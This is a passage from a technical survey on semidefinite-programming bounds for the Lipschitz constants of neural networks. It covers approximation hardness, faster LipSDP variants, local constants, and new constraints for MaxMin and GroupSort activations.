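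None of this bounds the error relative to the true constant. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate that constant within any factor for all three-layer networks. This limit also applies to methods that try to exclude impossible patterns. Wang and colleagues mention one by Chen, Lasserre, Magron and Pauwels, which writes the true constant of a ReLU network as a polynomial optimization problem and bounds it with a sequence of increasingly large SDPs. Each SDP gives a valid bound, but unless P = NP, no fixed step that runs in polynomial time can guarantee an approximation ratio for all three-layer networks.

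### Faster programs and other activation functions

Much of the later work is on making LipSDP faster. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes two approaches. One breaks the SDP into smaller ones, and the other transforms it into an equivalent problem for first-order methods, which need only gradients. Recasting Lipschitz SDPs as eigenvalue problems, mentioned earlier for the ℓ∞ program, is also meant to avoid the computational demands of standard solvers. According to the 2025 paper, methods based on LipSDP still scale much worse than the norm product.

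These methods give valid bounds even when they are less accurate, because any multipliers that satisfy the matrix inequality prove a bound. They may not keep the approximation ratio, however. Solving an equivalent problem fully preserves any ratio of the original SDP, but stopping early can give a looser bound. Splitting a network into pieces and multiplying their bounds can lose the ratio altogether. For example, splitting at every layer gives the norm product, which has no approximation ratio even for two layers.

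*Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023) computes SDP upper bounds on the local Lipschitz constant, which measures a network's sensitivity near a particular input. It also gives a test that can verify that a bound is exact. A successful test is a stronger result than an approximation ratio for that network and region, but it guarantees nothing about other networks.

Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024), in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, extend the method to activation functions that act on groups of units. The simplest is MaxMin, which takes two numbers and returns the larger followed by the smaller. Its ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is 1. One can write it with ReLUs as

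max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and min(x₁, x₂) = x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

but LipSDP then gives a bound of √2. The relaxation is not to blame for this error. Exactly one of the two ReLUs is on unless x₁ = x₂, but the formal constant also allows both to be on. The outputs are then x₁ and x₁, and this map has Lipschitz constant √2.

The new constraints apply to each group as a whole. Sorting leaves the sum of the numbers unchanged and never increases the distance between two inputs. When constraints based on these two facts replace the slope constraints, the SDP recovers the correct constant of 1 for MaxMin. For both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations, the same approach covers GroupSort, which sorts larger groups, and Householder activations, which reflect some inputs in a hyperplane. The ℓ2 theorem proves that the bounds are valid at any depth, but it gives no ratio.
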